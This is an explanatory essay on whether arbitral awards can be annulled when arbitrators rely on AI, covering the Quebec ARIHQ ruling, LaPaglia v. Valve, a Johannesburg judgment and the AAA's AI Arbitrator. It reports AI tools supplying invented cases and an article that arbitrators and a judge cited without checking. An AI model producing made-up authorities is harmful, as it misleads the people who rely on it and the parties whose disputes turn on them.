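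The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 on whether the claim was too late, and dismissed the claim a month later. Osman and the association then asked the court to set the award aside. They argued that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy, because Quebec's Civil Code forbids parties to agree on their own limitation periods and sets a three-year period for contract claims. They also argued that the arbitrator had delegated part of the decision to a generative AI tool, so they had not received the procedure they agreed to.

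Justice Martin Sheehan rejected the public policy argument. A court cannot annul an award for an error of law, even about a public policy rule, unless the result itself conflicts with fundamental principles. Quebec's Court of Appeal had also enforced a comparable clause in 2012, against a contractor who had 120 days to give notice of a claim, so real case law supported a conclusion close to the arbitrator's.

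Jeanniot had relied on five other authorities: a 2016 article by Frédéric Bachand, two Court of Appeal judgments, a Superior Court judgment and an arbitral award. Nobody could find the article. The reference numbers of the three judgments led to unrelated decisions. SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed that the arbitral award did not exist. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit set by statute, whereas Jeanniot had cited the nonexistent award for a 30-day limit in a contract.

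The health authority argued that the court could not find that AI was used, or that the authorities did not exist, without expert evidence. The judge disagreed, because the civil standard of proof is the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), and looking up the references was enough to meet it. Since every authority behind the arbitrator's own reasoning was fictitious, the judge concluded that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome". The judge annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

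The judge accepted that using AI is not in itself a ground for annulment, and Arbitration Matters' *Québec* likewise stresses that AI use in itself was not the issue. Arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks and help with translation or citations, if they remain responsible for the drafting. An award could survive if the AI use was minimal or concerned a less important issue. A court would then weigh the nature of the breach, the harm to the integrity of the procedure and the effect on the award.

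The law firm Mayer Brown describes the ruling as the first publicly reported annulment of an award for AI-generated reasoning. No appeal appears to have been reported. In late September 2026, *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, by the South African lawyer Dario Milo, still gave the ruling as the only example of an annulment (Milo, 2026).

### Delegation or failure to verify

Jeanniot later told Global Arbitration Review, a trade publication, that he had written the award himself from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*. He said he had then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning", and had not checked them. The judgment mentions no explanation from him and lists no counsel for him.

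If this account is true, the tool supplied five authorities and the arbitrator checked none. The same would be true if the tool had written the whole award, so it is impossible to tell from the citations which happened, and the judge went too far in treating delegation as the inevitable conclusion. A little evidence also supports Jeanniot. The passages of the award quoted in the French original of the Quebec Superior Court's judgment contain a misspelt surname ("Bachan") and a plural subject with a singular verb. Current language models rarely make such slips, so a person probably typed those sentences, unless the court introduced the errors when copying.

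But his account has a weakness, because the tool seems to have contributed more than footnotes. Several paragraphs of the award describe supposed court holdings, for example that clauses like this one are valid when they are clear and reasonable. Those holdings made up most of the legal argument, so if the tool supplied them, it supplied part of the reasoning, whatever the arbitrator intended.

The evidence proves a failure to verify on either account. The judge probably went on to consider delegation because of the limits on annulment. He could not review an ordinary legal error, such as citing a case that does not support the point, but he could review the same facts as a breach of procedure if they amounted to delegation.

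The court could have relied on a narrower ground, that an arbitrator who relies on cases nobody has read has not given the parties real reasons. An arbitrator who misreads a case has at least read it and formed a view. Quebec's Court of Appeal has already upheld the annulment of an award that gave no reasons. The narrower ground would have fitted the evidence better, although it stretches the idea of a missing statement of reasons.

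Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* treats delegation and failure to verify together, as the judge did, but an arbitrator can do one without the other. An arbitrator who asks a model who should win, adopts its answer without thinking, and then checks every citation has still delegated the decision. A rule about checking sources would not catch this breach, which is more serious than failing to verify.

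### Whether checking would have changed the result

The judge also had to consider how the fault affected the award. He concluded that it probably had a significant impact, because a party could reasonably think a more thorough check would have led the arbitrator to reconsider.

This fits poorly with his ruling on public policy. An arbitrator who discovered that all five authorities were fake would presumably have looked for real ones, and could have found the 2012 Court of Appeal case. He or she would most likely have made the same award, but cited real authorities.

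Still, the result was not certain. The judge had held only that the award did not offend public policy, not that it was correct, and the judgment records an argument that another arbitrator had decided the same issue differently. The 2012 case also recognises that, in exceptional cases, the party entitled to notice can waive the requirement by its conduct. The invented cases, as the award describes them, contain no such exception. The exception might have mattered here, because the health authority's letter rejecting the claim denied that an e-mail of 8 April had reopened negotiations, and an arbitrator who had read the real case might have asked about that e-mail.

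The judge did not make this point, and the exception may well have failed, since the award found that nobody had justified the delay. But an invented case can do harm even when it states roughly the right rule, because it lacks the qualifications that come with a real one.

### The court's description of AI

The judgment lists general risks of AI, some of which fit older software better than current tools. According to the judge, computer programs follow a programmed logic towards a predetermined result and are therefore too rigid for discretionary decisions. That fairly describes a tax calculator, but a language model learns patterns from large amounts of text and can answer the same question differently on two occasions. For an arbitrator, the danger is more often inconsistency than rigidity. The judge's next paragraph describes AI as statistical. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons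 for decision* (Blake, 2026) nevertheless repeats the point about programmed logic, and its title goes further than the judge did.

The judge also wrote that information given to an AI tool joins the system's database and may appear in answers to other users. That depends on the service. Some consumer chatbots use conversations to train later models unless the user opts out, and a model can sometimes reproduce text from its training. Contracts for business versions commonly rule out such training, though the supplier may still store the data for a while. Milo notes that American and British rulings on the loss of confidentiality concern "non-enterprise" tools. This distinction is more useful to an arbitrator choosing a product than the judge's general statement.

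Neither mistake affects the result, because the judge annulled the award for citing invented authorities. The mistakes would matter if another court relied on the description to condemn a secure tool that had only sorted exhibits.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

A challenger in California had much less evidence than was available in *ARIHQ*, where the references could be looked up. John LaPaglia, who bought computer games on Valve's Steam platform, claimed that Valve had broken competition law and overcharged him by about $3,267. An arbitrator heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers and rejected them all on 7 January 2025. LaPaglia asked a federal court to vacate the award. He argued on two conventional grounds that the arbitrator had combined the claims without his consent and had refused to admit an expert report. He also alleged that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision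 to AI.

*Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award* (Morrow, 2025) lists what the petitioner's lawyer saw as signs that the arbitrator had relied on AI. According to the petition, the award stated facts that nobody had put in evidence, about horror content on the gaming platform Roblox, a partnership between Sony and Microsoft, and competition from China. The arbitrator issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final brief, over Christmas and New Year, although the hearing had lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript. He had told the parties that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos Islands, and had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article about his aviation club.

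A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI had written the paragraph about Roblox. ChatGPT attributed it to AI, citing awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralisation.

The facts from outside the record are the most serious item, but they mainly support a different complaint, that the parties should have had a chance to answer them whether a person or a machine introduced them. They are weak evidence of AI use. The petition describes Roblox as a children's game with no horror elements, but Roblox hosts games made by its users, and horror is a popular genre there. The award dated the Sony and Microsoft partnership to "just last year", although the companies had announced it in 2019. That sentence could easily come from an old article, copied by either a hurried person or a model. The trip suggests a motive, and the aviation article shows only that the arbitrator knew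 how to use the tool.

ChatGPT's opinion adds almost no evidence. The petition gave no figures for how often ChatGPT is right about whether AI wrote a passage, and the clerk apparently did not test it on awards known to be the arbitrator's own work. The faults it listed are also typical of hasty human writing, whereas AI text tends to be fluent.

Valve replied in its brief, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed*, that the clerk's question about a single paragraph was the only purported evidence. It also pointed out that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel in the arbitration for citing cases fabricated by AI. The petition itself attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that does not contain it, and the blog traced the words to an annotation reproduced on a legal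 AI company's website. According to Reynolds in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, Valve also argued that people, too, write oddly and get facts wrong.

On 9 December 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition in *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding who was right. The petition raised no question of federal law, so a federal court could hear it only if the parties came from different states and more than $75,000 was at stake, and LaPaglia had been awarded nothing. He pointed to the legal fees he might recover in a new arbitration, but under a 2022 Supreme Court decision the judge could not look beyond the petition to the underlying dispute. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June. The decision offers no guidance on AI, but it shows that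 a consumer with a small claim may have to take this kind of challenge to a state court.

### A South African judgment with eleven discrepancies

In *FJL v TGO* (2026), three judges of the Johannesburg High Court had clear evidence of false citations but made no finding about AI. Two parents disagreed about whether to move their children from a private school to a cheaper public one. Acting judge Themba Khaba sided with the mother and ordered that the children stay where they were while the father sought permission to appeal. The father appealed urgently against that interim order. Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers filed a note listing 11 discrepancies in the judgment.

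According to Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge*, some real cases had the wrong citation, some quotations combined passages from other cases, and one authority, cited five times, did not exist. A senior law librarian and a court researcher confirmed the list of discrepancies. Legalbrief's *Acting Judge allegedly used AI to prepare ruling* (2026) reports that Khaba's finding that the harm to the children would be irreparable cited one of the references the father's lawyers could not verify.

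On 31 July 2026 the three judges dismissed the appeal, and the children stayed at the school. Broughton (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the judges found Khaba's eventual conclusions correct. One judge, Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately about the citations. She considered AI the most plausible explanation, "certainly for the fictitious reference", but did not find that Khaba had used it. Her caution was justified because people have always miscopied citations, though a nonexistent case is much harder to explain as a slip. She sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, the lawyers' regulator, so that it could investigate possible misconduct.

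Opperman based her reasoning on the constitutional right to a fair hearing before a court. Milo reports her view that a judgment "must reflect the Judge's considered view" and that the right would be breached if the true decision-maker were a machine. She also wanted judges to keep control over how courts develop, buy and use AI, according to Polity's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Judicial decision-making* (2026). The constitutional right does not apply to private arbitration, but Milo expects South African courts to use the existing grounds of misconduct and gross irregularity to set aside awards that arbitrators have effectively delegated to AI.

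The appeal judges in Johannesburg could decide for themselves whether the children should stay at the school, but Justice Sheehan could not decide Osman's claim himself. Limited court review usually protects arbitration awards, but here it meant that he could only annul the award or leave it in place with its five invented authorities. He acknowledged that the result might differ on an appeal, where a court could uphold a correct decision despite a procedural fault.

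### What the decisions on human helpers allow

Losing parties complained about arbitrators' assistants long before AI. In the English case *P v Q* (2017), the chair of a London tribunal meant to ask its secretary for a reaction to a letter from one of the parties, but sent the e-mail to that party's lawyers by mistake. The party asked the High Court to remove the other two arbitrators for leaving too much of their work to others. Popplewell J refused, holding that arbitrators must bring their own judgment to the decision. He said that the safest practice is not to ask a secretary for views on the substance of the case, but that asking for or receiving such views does not in itself show that the arbitrators failed to decide for themselves.

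The South African case went further, because the assistant had written a full draft of the award. The assistant, Milo, was a trainee in 1999 at a law firm where a partner was acting as arbitrator. The partner told Milo what he thought of the dispute and how to structure the award, then restructured and edited Milo's first draft. The losing company learned of this from the arbitrator's detailed fee note and sought a review of the award. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had expressly or impliedly agreed to substantive help, which could include a first draft prepared under the arbitrator's direction. The court held that the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues".

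These two cases suggest that a tribunal may get help with legal analysis and even with drafting, and they do not support a general ban on AI drafts. An arbitrator who reaches a conclusion, gives a tool detailed instructions and reworks the result has done much the same as Milo's supervisor. *P v Q* suggests that asking a model for its view of a notice clause would not automatically be a breach, though a cautious arbitrator would avoid doing so.

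LaPaglia's petition relied on a different kind of precedent, *Move v. Citigroup*, in which a US appeals court vacated an award in 2016 because a member of the panel had falsely claimed to be a lawyer. The petition wrongly presented it as a case about outsourcing, since the impostor was a duly appointed arbitrator. The case may still help a challenger because the court did not require proof that the impostor had changed the outcome, reasoning that nobody could measure one member's influence on the panel's deliberations. A party could make the same argument about an AI memorandum that an arbitrator read before deciding, but would first have to prove that the memorandum existed. In *Move*, there was no doubt that the impostor had sat on the panel.

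The misattributed quotation in the petition offers a closer parallel. It describes arbitrators who had other people examine the accounts and vouchers and adopted their conclusions without looking at the vouchers. A court held that this was enough to set the award aside. An arbitrator who adopts an AI summary of the invoices without opening any of them does much the same.

### Where the comparison with assistants breaks down

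The South African decision depended on consent, which is harder to infer when an arbitrator uses AI. Parties who appoint a busy senior lawyer may expect a junior to help with the research, but they cannot be assumed to have accepted a particular chatbot whose supplier and data practices they know nothing about. The argument for implied consent may become stronger as AI use becomes routine, but a tribunal that tells the parties how it plans to use AI does not need to rely on implied consent.

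A human assistant, unlike an AI tool, can also be held accountable for his work. If Milo had found no case on a point, he could have said so, and inventing five would probably have ended his career. The arbitrator could reasonably give some weight to that. An AI tool faces no such consequences, so its citations need more checking than a trainee's, even if it is right more often.

The order of work differs too. Milo wrote his draft after the arbitrator had explained his views, but an arbitrator using an AI tool can upload the file and have a complete draft within minutes, before forming any view. Both arbitrators might then spend an afternoon editing, and their finished awards might look identical. The South African test would treat them differently if a court knew the order of events.

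AI also has the advantage that it can keep every instruction and draft, while conversations between an arbitrator and an assistant usually leave only partial records. An arbitrator could use such a log to show that they had reached a conclusion first and had rejected the tool's suggestions. Mayer Brown advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they use AI, partly for their own protection. However, the log would also reveal their deliberations, which Quebec law requires them to keep secret. An arbitrator might therefore have to breach that duty to show the court evidence that would save the award.

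### Proving AI use from the text of an award

Invented authorities are unusually good evidence that an arbitrator relied on AI, because anyone can check them and people seldom invent cases by accident. Careful arbitrators, however, will not leave such evidence. One lawyer quoted by Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, called the Quebec case "kind of an anomaly", since the arbitrator had not followed current practice in checking citations. Simson asks how anyone could tell that an arbitrator had relied too much on AI without such obvious errors.

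Software that claims to recognise AI writing is unlikely to solve this, because the strength of its evidence depends on the share of awards that AI drafts, which nobody knows. Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-drafted awards and wrongly flags 10% of those written by people. If AI drafted one award in five, a flagged award would have about a 69% chance of being AI-drafted, which is enough on the balance of probabilities. If AI drafted only one in twenty, the chance would fall to about 32%, which is too low to meet that standard.

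Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether an arbitrator had delegated the decision. It could flag the award of an arbitrator who decided alone and then had a tool polish the prose, and it would clear the award of one who adopted a model's recommendation and wrote it up by hand.

Evidence of how a decision was made is more useful than evidence of its style. In *ARIHQ*, the health authority cited two Canadian cases in which courts had rejected complaints about Chinook, a spreadsheet-based program that immigration officers use to process applications. Justice Sheehan distinguished those cases because the evidence in them showed that an officer had made the decision. Chinook contains no AI, so the cases are of little help in understanding language models. But an arbitrator's dated note of a provisional view, written before opening the tool, could likewise be evidence that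 the arbitrator made the decision.

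## Whether undisclosed AI use could undo an award that contains no visible errors

In the Quebec case, anyone could look up the citations and find that they were false. A more careful arbitrator would avoid such errors. Suppose the refrigeration dispute goes to a sole arbitrator who, before forming a view, uploads both briefs to a chatbot and asks which side is right about the e-mail of 9 March. The chatbot answers that the seller is right, for reasons already in the seller's brief. The arbitrator adopts the answer, cites three real cases and dismisses the buyer's €400,000 claim. The award contains no mistakes a reader could spot, and the arbitrator tells nobody about the chatbot.

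If the buyer found out, it would have a respectable argument for annulment in several countries, but it would need to prove that the arbitrator had not thought the question through independently, which it could rarely do.

### Three separate complaints

The buyer might have up to three complaints, which commentators often run together: delegation, surprise and partiality.

A complaint of delegation is that the arbitrator let the chatbot decide, so it does not depend on the decision being wrong. Rodríguez (2026), in *Where is the Line?*, considers almost exactly this case and concludes that an arbitrator who relies on AI to decide has breached the mandate, even if the award has no errors and the arbitrator would have reached the same result alone.

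Surprise means that the award rests on something the buyer had no chance to answer. On the facts above this complaint fails, because the buyer had already replied to the seller's brief. It would be stronger if the chatbot had added a new point, for instance that the e-mail was not a proper notice because it did not mention the spoiled stock. But an arbitrator who thought of that point without AI, and first raised it in the award, would do the buyer the same harm.

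Partiality means that the arbitrator hid a fact that casts doubt on their impartiality. Rodríguez sees no reason why AI use alone would create a conflict of interest, and that seems right. But if the seller's parent company had built the chatbot and the arbitrator knew it, the arbitrator would have to disclose the connection under Article 12 of the Model Law, which covers any circumstances likely to raise justifiable doubts.

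An arbitrator's failure to disclose something matters most when it bears on partiality. In *Commonwealth Coatings* (1968), the US Supreme Court vacated an award because an arbitrator had not disclosed business dealings with one of the parties, although nobody alleged actual bias. Lim, D'Costa and Campbell, in *Arbitration*, describe England's Arbitration Act 2025 as an attempt to strengthen impartiality and disclosure. Neither the case nor the Act makes ordinary use of a chatbot a conflict of interest.

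### The grounds for annulment

The buyer must bring its complaint under a ground that the courts of the seat recognise. It cannot wait and resist enforcement abroad, because it lost as claimant and the award gives the seller little to enforce, except perhaps legal costs. If the chatbot had favoured the buyer, the seller could have both challenged the award at the seat and resisted enforcement abroad.

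| Ground | What the buyer would have to prove | Effect on the award |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from the agreed procedure (Model Law art. 34(2)(a)(iv); New York Convention art. V(1)(d)) | The chatbot made the decision, or the arbitrator broke an agreed rule about AI | The text requires none, but most courts want a serious defect or a link to the result |
| Inability to present its case (Model Law art. 34(2)(a)(ii); Convention art. V(1)(b)) | The award rests on something the buyer could not answer | In Singapore, the buyer's answer could reasonably have made a difference |
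| Public policy (Model Law art. 34(2)(b)(ii); Convention art. V(2)(b)) | A serious breach of basic procedural justice | Depends on the country |
| Serious irregularity (English Arbitration Act 1996, s. 68) | A failure of a kind listed in the Act, such as unfair conduct of the case | Substantial injustice |
| Breach of mandate (French Code of Civil Procedure, art. 1520(3°)) | AI in effect replaced the arbitrator | No separate test in the text |
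| Excess of powers (US Federal Arbitration Act, s. 10(a)(4)) | The arbitrator handed over the power to decide | No separate test in the text |

Non-disclosure alone satisfies none of these, unless the parties had agreed that the arbitrator would disclose AI use. Even then the result is uncertain. Rodríguez leaves open whether breaking such an agreement over a purely mechanical task would justify disqualification or annulment.

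**Agreed procedure** is probably the buyer's best ground in a Model Law country. The buyer would argue that the parties chose a particular person to decide, and that person did not. Wolters Kluwer reports that courts applying the Convention differ on what effect an irregularity must have had. Some ask whether it caused substantial injustice, others whether the outcome would have been different without it. The Model Law's drafting history suggests that a court may annul an award whatever the effect, but courts usually look for a serious error.

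Germany's version of the ground requires that the breach "presumably" affected the award. Gleiss Lutz's *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co* argues that arbitrators who adopt AI-generated content without assessing the facts and law themselves give up their power to decide. A German court that accepted this argument could annul the award even though all three cases are real.

The wording of the test can decide the case. In the earlier invented example, the arbitrator and the tool reach different answers in 32% of cases, so on those figures there is a 32% chance that this arbitrator, working alone, would have sided with the buyer. That is enough if the buyer must show that the result could reasonably have been different, but not if it must show that the result probably would have been different.

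**Inability to present a case.** The closest precedent is the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *DJP v DJO* (2025). The tribunal's chairman had also presided over two related arbitrations, and Watson Farley & Williams report that 212 of the award's 451 paragraphs came from the awards in those cases. According to Arbitration Law Monthly's *Rules of natural justice*, the award was set aside because the copying created an appearance of bias, kept the parties from addressing the copied material, and put the other two arbitrators on an unequal footing.

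According to the Singapore Court of Appeal, a tribunal that relies on material the parties could not access presumptively breaches the right to a fair hearing, subject to materiality and prejudice. The court also said that an adjudicator who copies from a textbook without attribution might be acting unprofessionally, but that a party would struggle to show prejudice.

A chatbot's answer falls somewhere between a textbook and a confidential award. Like the award, the parties cannot see it, and it addresses their own dispute. But if it only repeats arguments from the briefs, the buyer has lost no opportunity to respond. The buyer could also argue that the answer anchored the arbitrator, as the complaining party in Singapore said of the earlier awards. This argument is weaker against a chatbot because the chairman in Singapore had already committed himself to those conclusions in signed awards,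 and disagreeing with a chatbot is much less embarrassing than contradicting one's own award.

The Singapore ruling would matter more if there were three arbitrators and only the chair had consulted the chatbot. The court expects every arbitrator to have the same access to the material they use to decide. If the chatbot had added the point about the spoiled stock and the chair had passed it off as their own, the other two would not have known where it came from or how little it had been tested.

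In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, Omer Er argues that a public policy challenge becomes plausible if institutions do not disclose how far AI was involved and what data it used. This overstates the importance of nondisclosure when an arbitrator uses a chatbot privately. A court might find it intolerable for a machine to decide a case, but the main objection would then be to the delegation, which the buyer can already challenge under the agreed procedure. Public policy matters more at the enforcement stage, because each country applies its own.

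In England, a challenge under section 68 of the *Arbitration Act 1996* requires an irregularity that has caused or will cause substantial injustice to the applicant. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Challenging arbitration awards* quotes a report in which the committee behind the Act called the section a "long-stop" for extreme cases. Thomson Snell & Passmore's *Serious Irregularity* (2025) notes that courts expect a party to exhaust other remedies first, such as asking the tribunal for clarification.

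In England, the best guide to what counts as delegation is the High Court's ruling on the tribunal secretary, *P v Q & Ors* (2017). It requires independent judgment and reasonable diligence from each arbitrator. Popplewell J found that the chairman's time records supported him. The chairman had spent 45 hours on one of the disputed decisions and the secretary 33, and the judge thought the secretary's hours meant little if the chairman's own were sufficient. An arbitrator could make the same defence after spending two days on the refrigeration file, but not after billing 40 minutes.

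*P v Q* is only partly comparable. The challenger there wanted to remove two arbitrators, not annul an award, and the parties had agreed to the secretary without restricting what he could do, whereas nobody agreed to the chatbot. But the buyer would still have to show substantial injustice, which according to Mayer Brown means that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion. Mayer Brown adds that parties to most international commercial arbitrations in London have excluded appeals on points of law, so the buyer probably couldn't argue that the chatbot's interpretation of the clause was wrong.

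Mayer Brown expects a French court to annul an award if a party proves that the arbitrator signed a decision that AI had made. It points to Article 1450, which allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator. The roundtable contribution by Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath cites a similar rule in the United Arab Emirates.

The natural-person rule is of limited help to the buyer. It clearly prevents parties from appointing a chatbot, but the refrigeration arbitrator is a human being who held the office and signed the award, so the buyer would still have to prove that this person did not decide. Article 1450 is also a domestic arbitration rule, and Article 1506 of the code, as reformed in 2011, does not list it among those that extend to international cases. The ground for breach of mandate applies to international awards either way.

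Pashaeva (2025), in *AI and Exceeding Power*, explains that US courts read "exceeded their powers" narrowly. They intervene when arbitrators step outside the role the parties gave them, but not when arbitrators perform that role badly. She concludes that delegating judgment to a machine can invalidate an award, but suspicious timing and style are not enough.

The principle is sound, but her precedents offer it little support. She cites three cases as examples of delegation to other people. *Move v. Citigroup* concerned an impostor on the panel, and *Stivers v. Pierce* concerned alleged bias on a Nevada licensing board. The third is the 1853 Virginia case to which LaPaglia's petition attributed a quotation it does not contain. A US court asked to vacate the refrigeration award would have to rely mainly on the general idea that the parties gave only this arbitrator the power to decide.

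### Proving what happened in private

Parties often discover the grounds for this kind of challenge by luck. The party in *P v Q* found out only because the chairman misdirected an e-mail. In *DJP*, as Lim and colleagues explain, the copying came to light because the same respondent had taken part in the other arbitrations. The refrigeration buyer would need similar luck, such as an arbitrator mentioning the chatbot at a conference.

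A party challenging the award could not expect a court to order the arbitrator to hand over the chat log. In the High Court of Justice's first *P v Q & Ors* ruling (2017), the challenger asked for documents showing who had written the first drafts, how long they were and how quickly the other arbitrators had replied. Popplewell J refused because the answers were all part of the tribunal's deliberations. He said arbitrators should have to produce such documents "in the very rarest of cases, if ever". The protection covers notes, summaries and even the way a judge arranges files. It would presumably also cover a chat log, since the arbitrator created the log to decide the case.

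The judge had good reasons for this protection. Adjudicators need to explore ideas that lead nowhere, and if they feared disclosure, they would talk instead of writing things down. But the protection also makes it very hard to prove that an adjudicator delegated work to a secretary or a chatbot.

The buyer has one argument that was not available in *P v Q*. A chat log usually sits on an outside company's servers, and Gleiss Lutz reports that the Quebec judge regarded entering confidential information into an AI tool as in itself a breach of the secrecy of deliberations. The buyer could argue that an arbitrator who has shared deliberations with a software company cannot invoke their secrecy. It might also ask a court in the supplier's country for the log. The challenger in *P v Q* made a similar request to a US court, though Popplewell J wrote that his objections applied equally to those documents.

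A party's challenge to an award can fail even when the party has learned a good deal about a helper's role. The best-known dispute of this kind arose from the Yukos arbitrations, in which a tribunal ordered Russia to pay former shareholders of an oil company about $50 billion. *The Challenge of the Yukos Award* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2015) reports that the chairman told the parties in 2005 that an assistant, Martin Valasek, would provide administrative help. Russia later alleged that Valasek had taken part in the deliberations and in drafting the awards. Cuatrecasas reports that Russia argued both breach of mandate and improper composition of the tribunal, and that the Court of Appeal in The Hague rejected both arguments. The Dutch Supreme Court also rejected the complaint about the assistant, according to De Brauw (2021). *Dutch Supreme Court maintains Yukos awards in final ruling* (Wilts,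 2025) reports that the case continued over an allegation of fraud by the shareholders until the court's final ruling left the awards in place.

The refrigeration buyer could point out that Russia at least knew Valasek existed. Still, the Dutch decisions make it hard to argue that a court must annul an award merely because the parties did not fully know who or what helped write it.

### Deadlines and the right to object

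In England, according to Mayer Brown, section 73 extends the waiver rule from objections a party knew about to those it could have discovered with reasonable diligence. The refrigeration buyer should still be able to object, because reasonable diligence would not have revealed a private chat. It would be in a weaker position if it had noticed a chatbot window on the arbitrator's shared screen during a video hearing and said nothing until it lost.

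The time limit is a greater danger, because the Model Law allows three months and its text makes no exception for facts that emerge later. A buyer who learns about the chatbot in the fifth month may be too late, however strong its evidence. English law allows only 28 days, although the court can extend the period.

A party can strengthen a later challenge by asking the arbitrator at the first procedural meeting whether they intend to use AI on the merits. If the arbitrator says no and uses it anyway, the party can complain that the arbitrator gave a false assurance and did not disclose the AI use, and its lawyers can show that they were diligent.

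### What disclosure and consent can cure

Disclosing the tool's name does not cure the surprise, because the buyer needs to know the argument. If the chatbot raised the point about the spoiled stock, the arbitrator could write to both sides, ask whether it matters that the e-mail did not mention the stock, and give them a week to reply. That would cure the surprise even if the arbitrator did not mention the chatbot.

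Disclosure resolves most problems of partiality. Once the arbitrator reveals that the seller's parent company built the chatbot, the buyer can object, and if it doesn't, it will generally lose the right to object later.

Delegation is harder to cure, and Rodríguez maintains that it remains a clear breach of the mandate even when the arbitrator discloses it. This is correct if the arbitrator merely announces that a chatbot will decide, since an arbitrator cannot change the parties' agreement alone. But the parties grant the mandate, so their consent should count for more than an announcement. If both companies agreed in writing to accept a chatbot's answer on the notice clause, an arbitrator who adopted it would be carrying out the mandate. In the roundtable, Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers expect that courts should eventually give effect to clauses that entrust such judgments to AI-assisted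 decision-making.

Consent cannot, however, displace a mandatory rule that arbitrators must be human, and the Singapore court treats equal treatment and the right to present one's case as guarantees that parties cannot give up. Courts in other countries may also refuse enforcement under their own public policy. Consent also extends only to the uses the parties agreed to. A clause allowing "AI tools for research and drafting" covers a search for case law on notice, but it probably does not cover asking the AI who should win.

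Badly drafted AI clauses can increase the risk of annulment. Law360's *Mitigating AI-based challenges in arbitration* (2026) describes AI clauses in procedural orders and terms of reference as part of evolving best practice. But as Rodríguez points out, if the parties require disclosure of all AI use, an arbitrator who uses AI for a harmless mechanical task without saying so may have broken their agreement. A clause limited to AI use in work on the facts and law of the dispute avoids giving the losing side an argument for annulment based on undisclosed use of a translation tool.

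### How large the risk is

Some practitioners doubt that AI use will undo many awards. Jeffrey Hamera, the lawyer who called the Quebec case an anomaly, told Simson that courts defer heavily to awards: "Once the award is out there, it is usually enforced." The obstacles above support this view, at least for awards without fake citations.

Others expect AI to lead to more challenges to awards. Law360's *3 Int'l Arbitration Trends To Watch* (2026) lists an increase in such challenges among the trends experts attribute to AI, and A&O Shearman believes many more cases are pending. Richman and Sabbath warn that awards involving an AI arbitrator will attract closer scrutiny and may be more likely to be successfully challenged.

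Both sides can be right, because the number of challenges can rise while the success rate stays low. Even a failed challenge costs the winner money and delays payment, and *LaPaglia* shows that a party can bring one on very little evidence. The chance that the refrigeration arbitrator's award will be annulled is small, mainly because the buyer will probably never learn about the chatbot, but that does not excuse what the arbitrator did.

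Better records could change this, because parties will have more evidence to request once the EU AI Act's logging duties apply. Courts will then have to decide whether the secrecy of deliberations covers that evidence. If courts order disclosure too readily, arbitrators with something to hide may switch to tools that keep no logs, much as Popplewell J feared that arbitrators would stop writing down their thoughts.

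## What practice shows: the AAA's AI Arbitrator and surveys of arbitration users

The refrigeration arbitrator asked a chatbot for the answer and told nobody. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers cases, offers a service that gives AI much of the same work, but with the parties' agreement. Its AI Arbitrator reads the submissions, analyses the issues and drafts an award, and a human arbitrator reviews the draft and signs the final version. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the service opened on 3 November 2025. At first it took only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone, without hearing witnesses.

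### How a case runs

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure. The current version took effect on 18 February 2026. The association's main web page for the service, *AI Arbitrator*, adds some detail about what the software does at each stage.

1. Opt-in. The claimant files online, accepts the rules and pays $2,500, which covers the AAA's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent has 10 business days to agree. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the AAA handles the case in the traditional way if the parties' contract provides for AAA arbitration.
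2. Submissions. The claimant files its arguments and documents, the respondent answers and the claimant can reply, with 10 business days for each. A counterclaim costs another $2,500 and allows one more reply.
3. Party check. The system summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and that side confirms or corrects the result. The system then produces a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and both sides can comment.
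4. Appointment. The software picks a single human arbitrator from the AAA's roster, and the arbitrator must disclose any conflicts of interest.
5. Issue analysis. The arbitrator edits the system's summaries of the key issues. The system then analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
6. Draft award. The system drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part.
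7. Signature. The arbitrator signs the award, which is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The parties never see the issue analysis or the draft award. According to the law firm Dechert, the arbitrator first reads the case summary and the parties' comments, then directs the system to produce its legal analysis and draft. The arbitrator can therefore form a view before reading the system's analysis, although the rules do not require it.

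Under the rules, a party can have the human arbitrator removed more easily than it can stop the software from being used. If a party objects to the arbitrator for bias or another listed reason, the AAA "will remove" that person, so on a literal reading the objection is enough. A party that loses confidence in the software after opting in can leave only if the other side agrees or the AAA decides that the case does not fit the platform.

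### How the AAA built the system

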